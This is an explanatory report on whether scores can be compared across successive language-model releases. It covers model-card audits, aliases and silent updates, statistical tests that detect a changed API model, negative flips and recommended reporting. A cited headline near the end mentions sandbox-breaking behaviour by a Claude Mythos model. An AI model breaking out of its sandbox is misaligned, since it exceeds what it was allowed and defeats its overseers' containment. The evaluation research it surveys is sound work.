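Islam and Zaman gave a release credit for earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied. A release could therefore lose credit even if the developer hadn't withdrawn a document or changed its methods. This rule is strict, but it is right for comparing versions, because without such a statement a reader can't tell whether the method changed. A single sentence such as "the data processing is the same as for version 2" would have been enough to keep the credit.

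The audit doesn't cover benchmark scores, so the 38 losses aren't missing metrics. The rate for evaluation results could be higher or lower. Developers have more reason to publish scores than details of their training data. The reasoning behind the rule still applies to a card that gives a new score without restating the setup.

One of the 24 criteria bears directly on scores. It requires the developer to disclose the overlap between the training data and the test questions, and none of the 41 releases met it. The criterion is demanding, since reporting the overlap for only a few benchmarks wasn't enough. But without this information, readers can't rule out that a higher score comes from memorised answers.

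### Do successive releases report the same benchmarks?

None of these studies counted how many benchmarks carry over from one release's card to the next. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) comes closer. It examined reasoning benchmarks in three model families and found that the choice of benchmarks can vary between releases, even within a family. The paper links this partly to benchmarks becoming so easy that they no longer separate the best models.

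Some leading developers have stopped publishing scores on two of the best-known benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 has a developer-published score on MMLU or MATH-500. Many strong models score above 90 on MMLU, so dropping it has little effect on ranking them, but it makes it harder to trace one model family over several years, because the early releases may have scores on no other benchmark.

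Even when several sources report the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which presents a method for training language models after pretraining, compares its results only with published scores from the same benchmark version. It leaves out scores with no stated version, even those from the model's developer. Even with this rule, the same model could have several scores. Three organisations reported 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48 for Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. That range is equivalent to about one problem and could easily be noise. GPT-OSS-120B's scores on MultiChallenge were much further apart, at 58.29 in a report from NVIDIA and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. A different grader could explain this gap, since OpenAI replaced the default grader for MultiChallenge.

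With open weights, a reader doesn't have to depend on the cards. *The Moving Target* (2026) ran the same tests under one fixed protocol on three generations of each of four open chat model families. This works only while the old weights remain available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the owner of an open model can still update it or take it down, so anyone planning such a comparison should keep a copy of the weights. Outsiders can't copy a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

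## Can published scores be tied to the model a company is serving?

Someone who downloads a model can check its files against a hash, but someone who uses a company's API, an interface for other programs, sends a request with a model name, and the company decides which model runs under that name. A model card with every score and setting filled in can therefore describe a different model from the one the company is serving.

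### Names that move

Customers can request a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is one fixed model with its own identifier, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias, such as `gpt-5`, is a name that the company can later point at a different snapshot. Aliases save customers from editing their software at every release, but a score published for an alias soon goes out of date.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has served a series of models under the alias `deepseek-chat`. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades to the model behind the alias between May 2024 and December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Two of them came a week apart in September 2025, so a researcher who sent questions to `deepseek-chat` from 20 to 30 September would have tested three models under one name. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at V4-Flash and scheduled that name for retirement in July.

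DeepSeek published before-and-after scores for some of these upgrades. In March 2025, for instance, the model's AIME score rose from 39.6 to 59.4. Those figures help only if the reader knows when someone used the model.

A provider can also point a name with a version number to a different model. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` referred to a preview model in April 2026 and to a retrained one from 31 July. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, so the name had referred to three models in under five months. The newer name `deepseek-flash` began referring to an upgraded model on 17 October. DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 31.2 in September and 42.3 in October. Only the October entry names the software in which the model worked (Claude Code), so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the model.

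DeepSeek gave a version and a date for each of these updates, so none of them were silent. A silent update is a change to a served model or system that nobody has publicly linked to a named version and date.

### Changes around fixed weights

Even when a model name always refers to the same weights, the company can change the system prompt, the filters, the routing or the hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. The chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt three times, because of rogue employees or a bad update. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even accurate scores in the Claude Sonnet 4 model card might not have described the performance those customers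 received.

Companies can also serve the same model differently under the same name. Many customers use a model through an inference host, a company that runs other developers' models. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

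### What companies disclose

The Silent Updates study (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) is the most detailed check of whether outsiders can connect an evaluation to a served model. It scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies, safety evaluations and whether outsiders can monitor or reproduce the model's behaviour. It scored seven inference hosts on a separate list of four questions. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for every score. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores.

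The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, with 23, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Meta came last with 8 points.

| What the company publishes or allows | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
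| A documented identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Independent benchmarking, under its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to trace a response back to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Pinning a model means requesting a version that the company has said will not change. All nine companies put a version or date in their model names, but only five document that the named version will not change.

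OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but it doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced which scores. API customers can request the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but they can't use the card to match the published scores to it.

Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the card's results on dangerous capabilities are the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so not all of them describe the released model.

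Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic a zero for tracing a response, even though a customer who pins Claude Opus 4.7 can easily find the matching system card. Their reason was that the model name in an API response is only the company's own statement, and nobody outside can check that the weights, system prompt and filters match those evaluated. By that standard, a company could label everything correctly and still score zero. The score means that outsiders lack proof, and it isn't evidence that any company served the wrong model.

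Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but these mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in an existing model's behaviour, and only two flag changes relevant to safety.

Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model. Replicate went furthest in identifying what it serves. It labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this lets an evaluator confirm later that the served files are identical to the tested ones. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, but if an honest host swapped a model by accident, the label would change.

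Terms of service may prevent outsiders from testing the models themselves. The study counts six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while the other five forbid using the service to build competing products, which might or might not cover an academic test.

The study has several limits:

- The audit checked the evidence but didn't include a second, independent scoring, so nobody knows how often another rater would disagree.
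- The researchers looked only at what companies disclose. They didn't measure how many silent updates took place.
- The questions about tracing concern safety evaluations. Benchmark scores in the same documents probably have the same problem, but the study didn't count them.
- Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.
- The scores describe one moment. The study treats `deepseek-chat` as a current name, although DeepSeek had set its retirement for 24 July, before the study appeared.

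Rules that would oblige companies to document such changes are a separate matter, which a later section covers.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In 2023, many ChatGPT users came to believe that GPT-4 was getting worse. OpenAI hadn't described any such change, and it denied that the model had deteriorated. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, and of its predecessor GPT-3.5, and found large differences.

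| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions on whether a number is prime | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 50 coding problems, answer submitted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same problems, after removing text that isn't code | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The last row comes from a revised version of the paper. The first two rows were the ones that spread, and many people took them as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

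Within weeks, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, though neither can identify primes. They then tried 500 numbers that were not prime. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime and the June snapshot almost always answered that it wasn't, so each did well on one set and badly on the other. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

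Their own test also used a narrow set of numbers. To prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, they left out every number with a prime factor below 30, which excludes about 84% of whole numbers, including every even one. The test therefore showed that both snapshots were guessing on hard cases, but not how either would do on easier ones.

The drop in coding had a simpler cause, a change in formatting. The June snapshot put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only and sent each answer straight to LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs, which rejected the extra marks. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the formatting explained the drop. With the marks removed, the June snapshot solved more problems than the March one. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the study hadn't evaluated whether the code was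 correct, which isn't quite right, because LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the site's tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's behaviour from its capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt. They showed that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. In slides from October 2023, they summed up the change by saying that the model had the same abilities but needed slightly different prompts to bring them out (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

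Chen and colleagues showed that the behaviour had changed greatly, and their critics agreed. When asked to think step by step about a prime number, the March snapshot wrote 821 characters on average and the June snapshot wrote 4. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added a counting task whose answers varied, so that always answering "yes" or "no" couldn't produce the result. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June with the step-by-step instruction, but rose from 27% to 32% without it. The instruction had stopped working, which is a serious problem for anyone whose software depended on it, even if the model could still do the task with another prompt.

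The two snapshots had separate, dated names, so this wasn't an undisclosed swap, but users had no description of the differences. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought the missing release notes might be the bigger story. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways (Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*).

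### How to detect a change from the answers alone

OpenAI kept both GPT-4 snapshots available, so the researchers could run them side by side. When a company offers only one name, outsiders can still collect answers at two different times and test whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a procedure for this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect about ten answers to each from a reference, which can be a copy of the open weights or the same service at an earlier date.
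2. Collect the same number of answers from the service under test, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same character or token. This is their similarity.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets from the average similarities.
5. Find out how large a distance chance alone produces, for example by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the sets differ.

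The distance in step 4 is

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between the two

If a prompt asks for a colour and the reference model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the service splits its answers evenly between "blue" and "red", two of its answers match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the service matches one from the reference model with probability 0.5 too. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service also answered "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the distance would be zero.

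Such a test can raise a false alarm about an unchanged service, at a rate the tester chooses in step 5. At a rate of 5%, someone who tested a service every hour would get about one false alarm a day, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold. The test can also miss a real change. When Gao and colleagues tried it on compressed and watermarked copies of five models, it detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It almost always detected when one developer's model replaced another's, but it detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

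In the summer of 2024, the researchers compared 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, with Meta's released Llama weights. They lowered the test's false-alarm rate to 1%, so fewer than one failure would be expected if all 31 endpoints were faithful to those weights. Eleven failed, including every one from Perplexity. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

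### Why the test can't show whether a model improved

The distance formula doesn't use correct answers, and swapping the reference and the service gives the same result. The distance therefore can't show whether a change made the service more or less accurate. A service that corrects 50 of the old model's mistakes can be as far from the reference as one that introduces 50 new mistakes.

Gao and colleagues compared the distance between versions with their difference in accuracy on HumanEval, where software can mark the answers. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of that difference (R² = 0.392). For example, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were far apart in distance but had similar accuracy. Both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but one wrote plausible, incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Finding out which of two versions is better requires marking their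 answers.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Later methods differ mainly in what the tester needs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs locally, so it works only for models with open weights. As *DiFR* (2025) describes the method, the tester collects one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probabilities that the local copy assigns. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly.

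Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with each answer, and these reveal much more about the model than the answer does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token and compare the average log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the procedure from Gao and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915 at distinguishing slightly altered models from unaltered ones, while Gao and colleagues' procedure scored 0.670. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

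Chauvin and several of the same colleagues removed that requirement in their 2026 paper. They look for prompts where a model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding errors determine which of the two appears. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing in the answers.

The error rates for one such prompt are easy to work out. If the model is unchanged and still chooses evenly between two tokens, the chance that n answers all show the same token is

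2 × (1/2)^n

With three answers, the chance that one token goes missing even though the model hasn't changed is 25%, so a monitor that treated every missing token as a change would often raise false alarms. With ten answers, the chance is 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues collected only three answers per prompt each day to keep costs down, but they used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

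The two monitoring projects found that changes are fairly common:

| | Log probabilities | Tied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Period | Over four months | 23 days |
| Checks | Hourly | Daily |
| Suspected changes | 37, at 29 endpoints | 8 endpoints |

Almost none of these suspected changes have a confirmed cause. In the first project, the researchers asked four providers about changes they suspected. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details. In the second project, Together AI's changelog explained one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. Customers who hadn't read the changelog would have believed they were still using the old model.

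Some alarms may reflect trivial changes. At one endpoint in the first project, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial edit to the tokenizer. They don't try to distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, arguing that anything that systematically changes the answers matters to users.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested more recent models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The paper is about relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The method asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Each audit used five such questions and 250 requests, and cost less than five cents. At a false-alarm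 rate of about 5%, the method detected most substitutions among 16 models. But it could also raise the alarm when the relay served the right model with different settings, such as another system prompt, and the answers alone can't distinguish that from a substitution.

All these tests need a trusted reference. For an open model, the tester can use the published weights, and for a relay, the developer's own service. For a developer's own closed model, the tester can use only the service's earlier answers. A difference from those answers probably means that the service has changed since the tester began collecting them. Even if the test finds no difference, the service may not be running the model in the system card, because no outsider has answers from the model that the company evaluated.

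## What do the gaps cost people who build on a model?

A team that has built a product on version 1 of a model can switch to version 2 straight away, test it first, or stay on version 1. If the team switches without testing, its customers may be the first to notice new errors. Testing takes money and staff time for every release. If the team stays on version 1, it goes without version 2's improvements, and a company that serves the model may retire version 1. Comparable scores for the two versions would make this choice easier.

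### How a better model can make a product worse

Teams often build a product around the known mistakes of the model they have. Suppose version 1 of the newspaper's comment filter mislabels 50 of 1,000 comments, 40 of them in Spanish. The newspaper has a moderator read every Spanish comment, so only 10 mistakes get through. Version 2 mislabels 40 comments, 10 in Spanish and 30 in English. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the moderator still reads only the Spanish comments, so 30 mistakes get through instead of 10. The newspaper could have foreseen this from a results table broken down by language.

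A prompt that worked for the old version can also fail with the new one. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied how language models grade the relevance of search results to a query, a job that companies increasingly give them. They kept the prompts fixed, swapped in successive versions of each model, and compared the models' grades (0 to 3) with human ones. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a grade directly. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well a passage answers a list of questions, and software turns the ratings into a grade. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the human grade on one of the two test collections.

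| Upgrade | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

Two teams that moved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini on the same day could have had opposite results, depending on their prompts. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers ran five Gemini Flash models three times each, the scores varied by less than 0.1 points.

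Yu and colleagues write that GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of its predecessor's correct grades under UMBRELA, but their averages imply that it lost nearly half. GPT-4o mini was right at most 60% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower the average by no more than 17 points. The average fell by more than 20, so the 28.0% must be a share of all grades. If the Gemini figure is also a share of all grades, that upgrade lost roughly a tenth of the old version's correct grades, even though its average rose.

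A team might recover the lost accuracy by rewriting its prompt for GPT-5 mini, but it would then have to check the new prompt against human grades. Yu and colleagues point out that repeating this work at every upgrade undermines a main attraction of using a model for the job.

### How many correct answers does an upgrade lose?

Researchers first studied these lost answers, or negative flips, in image classifiers. Yan and colleagues at Amazon argued that reducing them can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error rate. Their method, Focal Distillation, trains the new model to match the old one's outputs and gives extra weight to images the old one classified correctly.

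*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, Apple, 2024) reports negative flips in every kind of language model update it describes, including Llama 1 to Llama 2, with rates above 60% in some cases. Such high rates need careful interpretation because some tasks, such as summarising dialogues, are scored on a sliding scale rather than as right or wrong, so even a small drop can count as a flip. The researchers also trained a small add-on for the new model that reduced flips while mostly keeping its gains.

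In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested five upgrades of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on six benchmarks. The table covers MMLU-Pro and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Upgrade | MMLU-Pro: gain in points | MMLU-Pro: correct answers lost | GSM8K: gain in points | GSM8K: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
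| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

Qwen3's 2.1-point gain on the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions is a net gain of about 63 correct answers. Since 365 answers went from right to wrong, about 428 must have gone from wrong to right.

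The size of a gain is a poor guide to how many correct answers are lost. The MUSCLE paper found more of these losses when the gain was small, and the MMLU-Pro results roughly fit that pattern. On GSM8K, however, Mistral had the second-largest gain and by far the highest share of lost answers.

The MMLU-Pro rates probably overstate the losses most users would experience. The models had to choose an option without reasoning first, so some of the old version's correct answers were lucky guesses, and a new version can get those questions wrong without being any less capable. On GSM8K, the models worked through each problem, and four of the five upgrades lost fewer than 9% of the correct answers. But on a harder mathematics benchmark, where the models also reasoned first, the Mistral upgrade lost 248 of 449 correct answers.

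Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, so that a team could check those or send them back to the old model. No signal worked well everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.63 at picking out flips among all the questions, where guessing would score 0.5. They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version in three test cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, equivalent to solving about three more of 164 programming problems. A team using this method would have to keep both versions running.

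Staying on the old version can leave more errors in place than it prevents. In the search-grading study, the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of the grades under UMBRELA and fixed 21.8%. A team that postponed the upgrade would have missed about three corrections for every new error it avoided.

### What producers and consumers report

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub (consumers). Both groups answered as people choosing a model to reuse.

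| Answer | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation is critical when choosing a model | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results are critical | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Top-three risk: performance doesn't match claims | 32.0% | 42.1% |
| Top-three risk: incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Top-three risk: lack of reproducibility | 28.0% | 25.3% |

Consumers worried most about models that don't perform as claimed, and one wrote that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". Yet only about a quarter called benchmark results critical. The rest may not trust the published numbers, but the table doesn't show their reasons.

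Only 22% of producers said they completely document more than four-fifths of their models. Time pressure always or often gets in the way for 64%, and the technical difficulty of recording every detail does for 38%. Producers also reported often lacking a clear standard for what to include (28%), while only 13% said competition was always or often an obstacle. By their account, most gaps come from haste, but a producer who had left out a weak score might not admit it in a survey.

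Producers also have little visible incentive to report results in structured metadata. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The most downloaded models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234, but popularity was almost unrelated to whether a model's metadata included performance results. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't cover scores that appear only in a card's text.

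Most producers in the survey said they put evaluation metrics in the README, while consumers most often expected to find them in the model card. This mismatch is less serious than it looks because the two are the same file on Hugging Face.

When documentation is incomplete, consumers search GitHub, papers and forums, run their own small tests, or choose another model. One said they used a model only as an experimental baseline if doubts remained.

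Only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers responded to the survey, and the second round of invitations was limited to recently active people. Those who had suffered from bad documentation may have been more likely to reply. Even so, only 8.6% of the consumers who answered the question, apparently six people, said that choosing a model was hard. Ajibode and colleagues say that those who found it easy had developed good workarounds, but they give no evidence for this.

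Discussion forums offer more direct evidence, but not much of it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 popular models for *When Models Meet Users*. Fourteen threads compared versions of a model, and 121 were about getting a model to run. Seven concerned attempts to reproduce a published score, including one in which a user got 66.64 instead of the reported 68.4. These counts would miss users who gave up on a model without posting, and companies that found a problem after deployment and kept it private.

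The flip counts show that an upgrade can do damage that doesn't show up in average scores, but nobody has estimated what that damage costs. None of these studies measured how many hours teams spend repeating tests, how long they delay upgrades, or how many failures a better model card would have prevented.

### The price of running the tests again

The cost of repeating published evaluations is easier to estimate. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of rerunning the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their shared database, assuming 1,000 questions per evaluation, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. In two of their three estimates, a second model grades the answers, which adds 60% to the token count.

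| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Grader | Cost per evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.40 | No | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| $3 / $15 | Yes | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| $5 / $25 | Yes | $1.60 | $368,000 |

The researchers consider the lowest figure unrealistic, which leaves an estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars. That estimate excludes agents, long reasoning, repeated runs, failed attempts and human labour. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens per question at the middle price, one evaluation would cost about $30 before grading, compared with $0.60 under the original assumption of twenty tokens, or about one sentence.

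No single team needs to rerun the whole database, though. Testing two versions of a model on ten benchmarks, five times each, would cost about $3,000 at $30 per run. A company can afford that, but many companies may be paying for the same tests because the first results weren't usable. Teams also can't rerun a served model that its developer has retired, or exactly repeat a test whose settings nobody recorded, however much they spend.

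### What auditors and regulators lose

Suppose version 1's system card reports harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests and version 2's reports 1%, but the company rewrote the requests and replaced the grader between versions. A regulator can't tell whether the model became safer or the test became easier. If the company had promised to fix a weakness, an auditor couldn't confirm the fix. After an accident, investigators couldn't use the scores to determine whether the dangerous behaviour began with the latest version or had existed for years.

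Changing only the scoring tool can cause this confusion. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who found that updates to a commercial service for scoring toxicity could change earlier results and even the models' ranking. According to Batzner and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires risk assessments to be reproducible, but current reporting lacks even the basic standardisation needed for this.

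An average that can be compared across versions may still not be enough to judge safety. Version 2 could refuse a larger share of dangerous requests than version 1 and still answer one about nerve agents that version 1 refused. An auditor would need the results for each request to find that change, and could get them confidentially if publishing them would be dangerous.

### Don't users have to test for themselves anyway?

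Careful teams test a new version on their own tasks before switching, whatever the model card contains, so they may lose little when scores are missing. The search-grading results partly support this. The same upgrade helped with one prompt and hurt with another, and no team could have predicted the difference from a general benchmark score.

Comparable public results would help a team with limited time decide which upgrades to test thoroughly. Under UMBRELA, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke 2.3% of the grades, while the one from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini broke 28.0%. A team that used both Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-4o mini would know to test the GPT upgrade first.

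Public results can also show which abilities to test. Qwen3 got wrong 2.6% of the school mathematics questions that its predecessor had answered correctly, and 29.3% of those on MMLU-Pro. A team building an arithmetic tutor might therefore start with a quick check, while a team building a general-knowledge quiz should plan a longer one. These figures did not come from a model card, and Sheng and Lu had to run both versions to get them.

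A team's own test is usually too small to catch rare failures. If version 2 newly fails on 1% of the questions that matter to a product, a test of 100 such questions has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the problem. A public benchmark with 5,000 similar questions would contain about 50 of these failures, and the team could find them if the developer had published the results for each question.

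## How should a developer test and report a new version?

A developer should run the old and new versions on the same test, under the same settings, and publish both scores together. Readers then don't have to match up numbers from two documents. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the test items, the harness version and the settings before seeing any results, and save them.
2. Run both versions under those settings.
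3. Publish the item-level results, or at least how many items the new version fixed and how many it broke.
4. Give the uncertainty of the difference, using the paired formula.
5. Name the exact revision or snapshot of both models.
6. Keep the old figures available, and mark every correction with its date.
7. List any metric or benchmark dropped since the last card, with its last score and the reason.

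### Deciding in advance what would count

A developer who chooses benchmarks after seeing the results can easily favour the flattering ones, even unintentionally. Listing the benchmarks in a written plan beforehand makes this harder. The plan should also state what result would count as a decline or as crossing a safety threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, gives an example of a missing numerical threshold. In one biological risk exercise, teams of experts worked on research problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asks what number would have crossed it.

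This kind of test is also hard to repeat exactly, because a team that has worked through a problem with the old model already knows the problem when it tests the new one. The developer can assign different teams to the two models at random, but then needs enough teams to average out differences in skill.

### Running the old version again

The score in the old version's card is often unusable for comparison, because the benchmark, harness or grader has changed since. Field tests are hard to compare for the same reason, because their conditions change too. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's bug-finding figures "across respective scanning campaigns". The engineer also said that each round of scanning had left fewer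 and subtler bugs. That should have made the newer model's job harder, so the doubling may understate its progress. But the campaigns may also have differed in length, budget or method. Mozilla could compare the models directly by running both on one frozen copy of the code.

Testing the old version as well can more than double the number of tokens needed. *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model used 226,000 tokens per task on BrowseComp, the web search test, while the older Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would need over a billion tokens for 1,000 tasks.

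A developer who can't do a full rerun can test both versions on the same random sample of items. If the versions disagree on about 10% of items, a sample of 500 gives the difference in their scores a standard error of 1.4 points, so the developer has a good chance of detecting a 4-point change. With 5,000 items, the developer also has a good chance of detecting a change of about 1.3 points.

When a developer retires a model, its customers lose access, but the developer can keep the weights and run the model again. Keeping the same grader may be harder if another company owns it. If the developer loses access to the grader, it can have a new one mark both versions' answers, provided it saved the old version's.

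### Reporting declines as well as gains

An average can hide a trade-off that matters to users. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that, on cybersecurity tasks in a coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A single score for correct decisions could have stayed the same despite both changes.

Counts of fixed and broken items may need a third category for questions the model declined to answer. In tests of factual knowledge without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A company using the model to answer medical questions might still care a great deal about the extra wrong answers.

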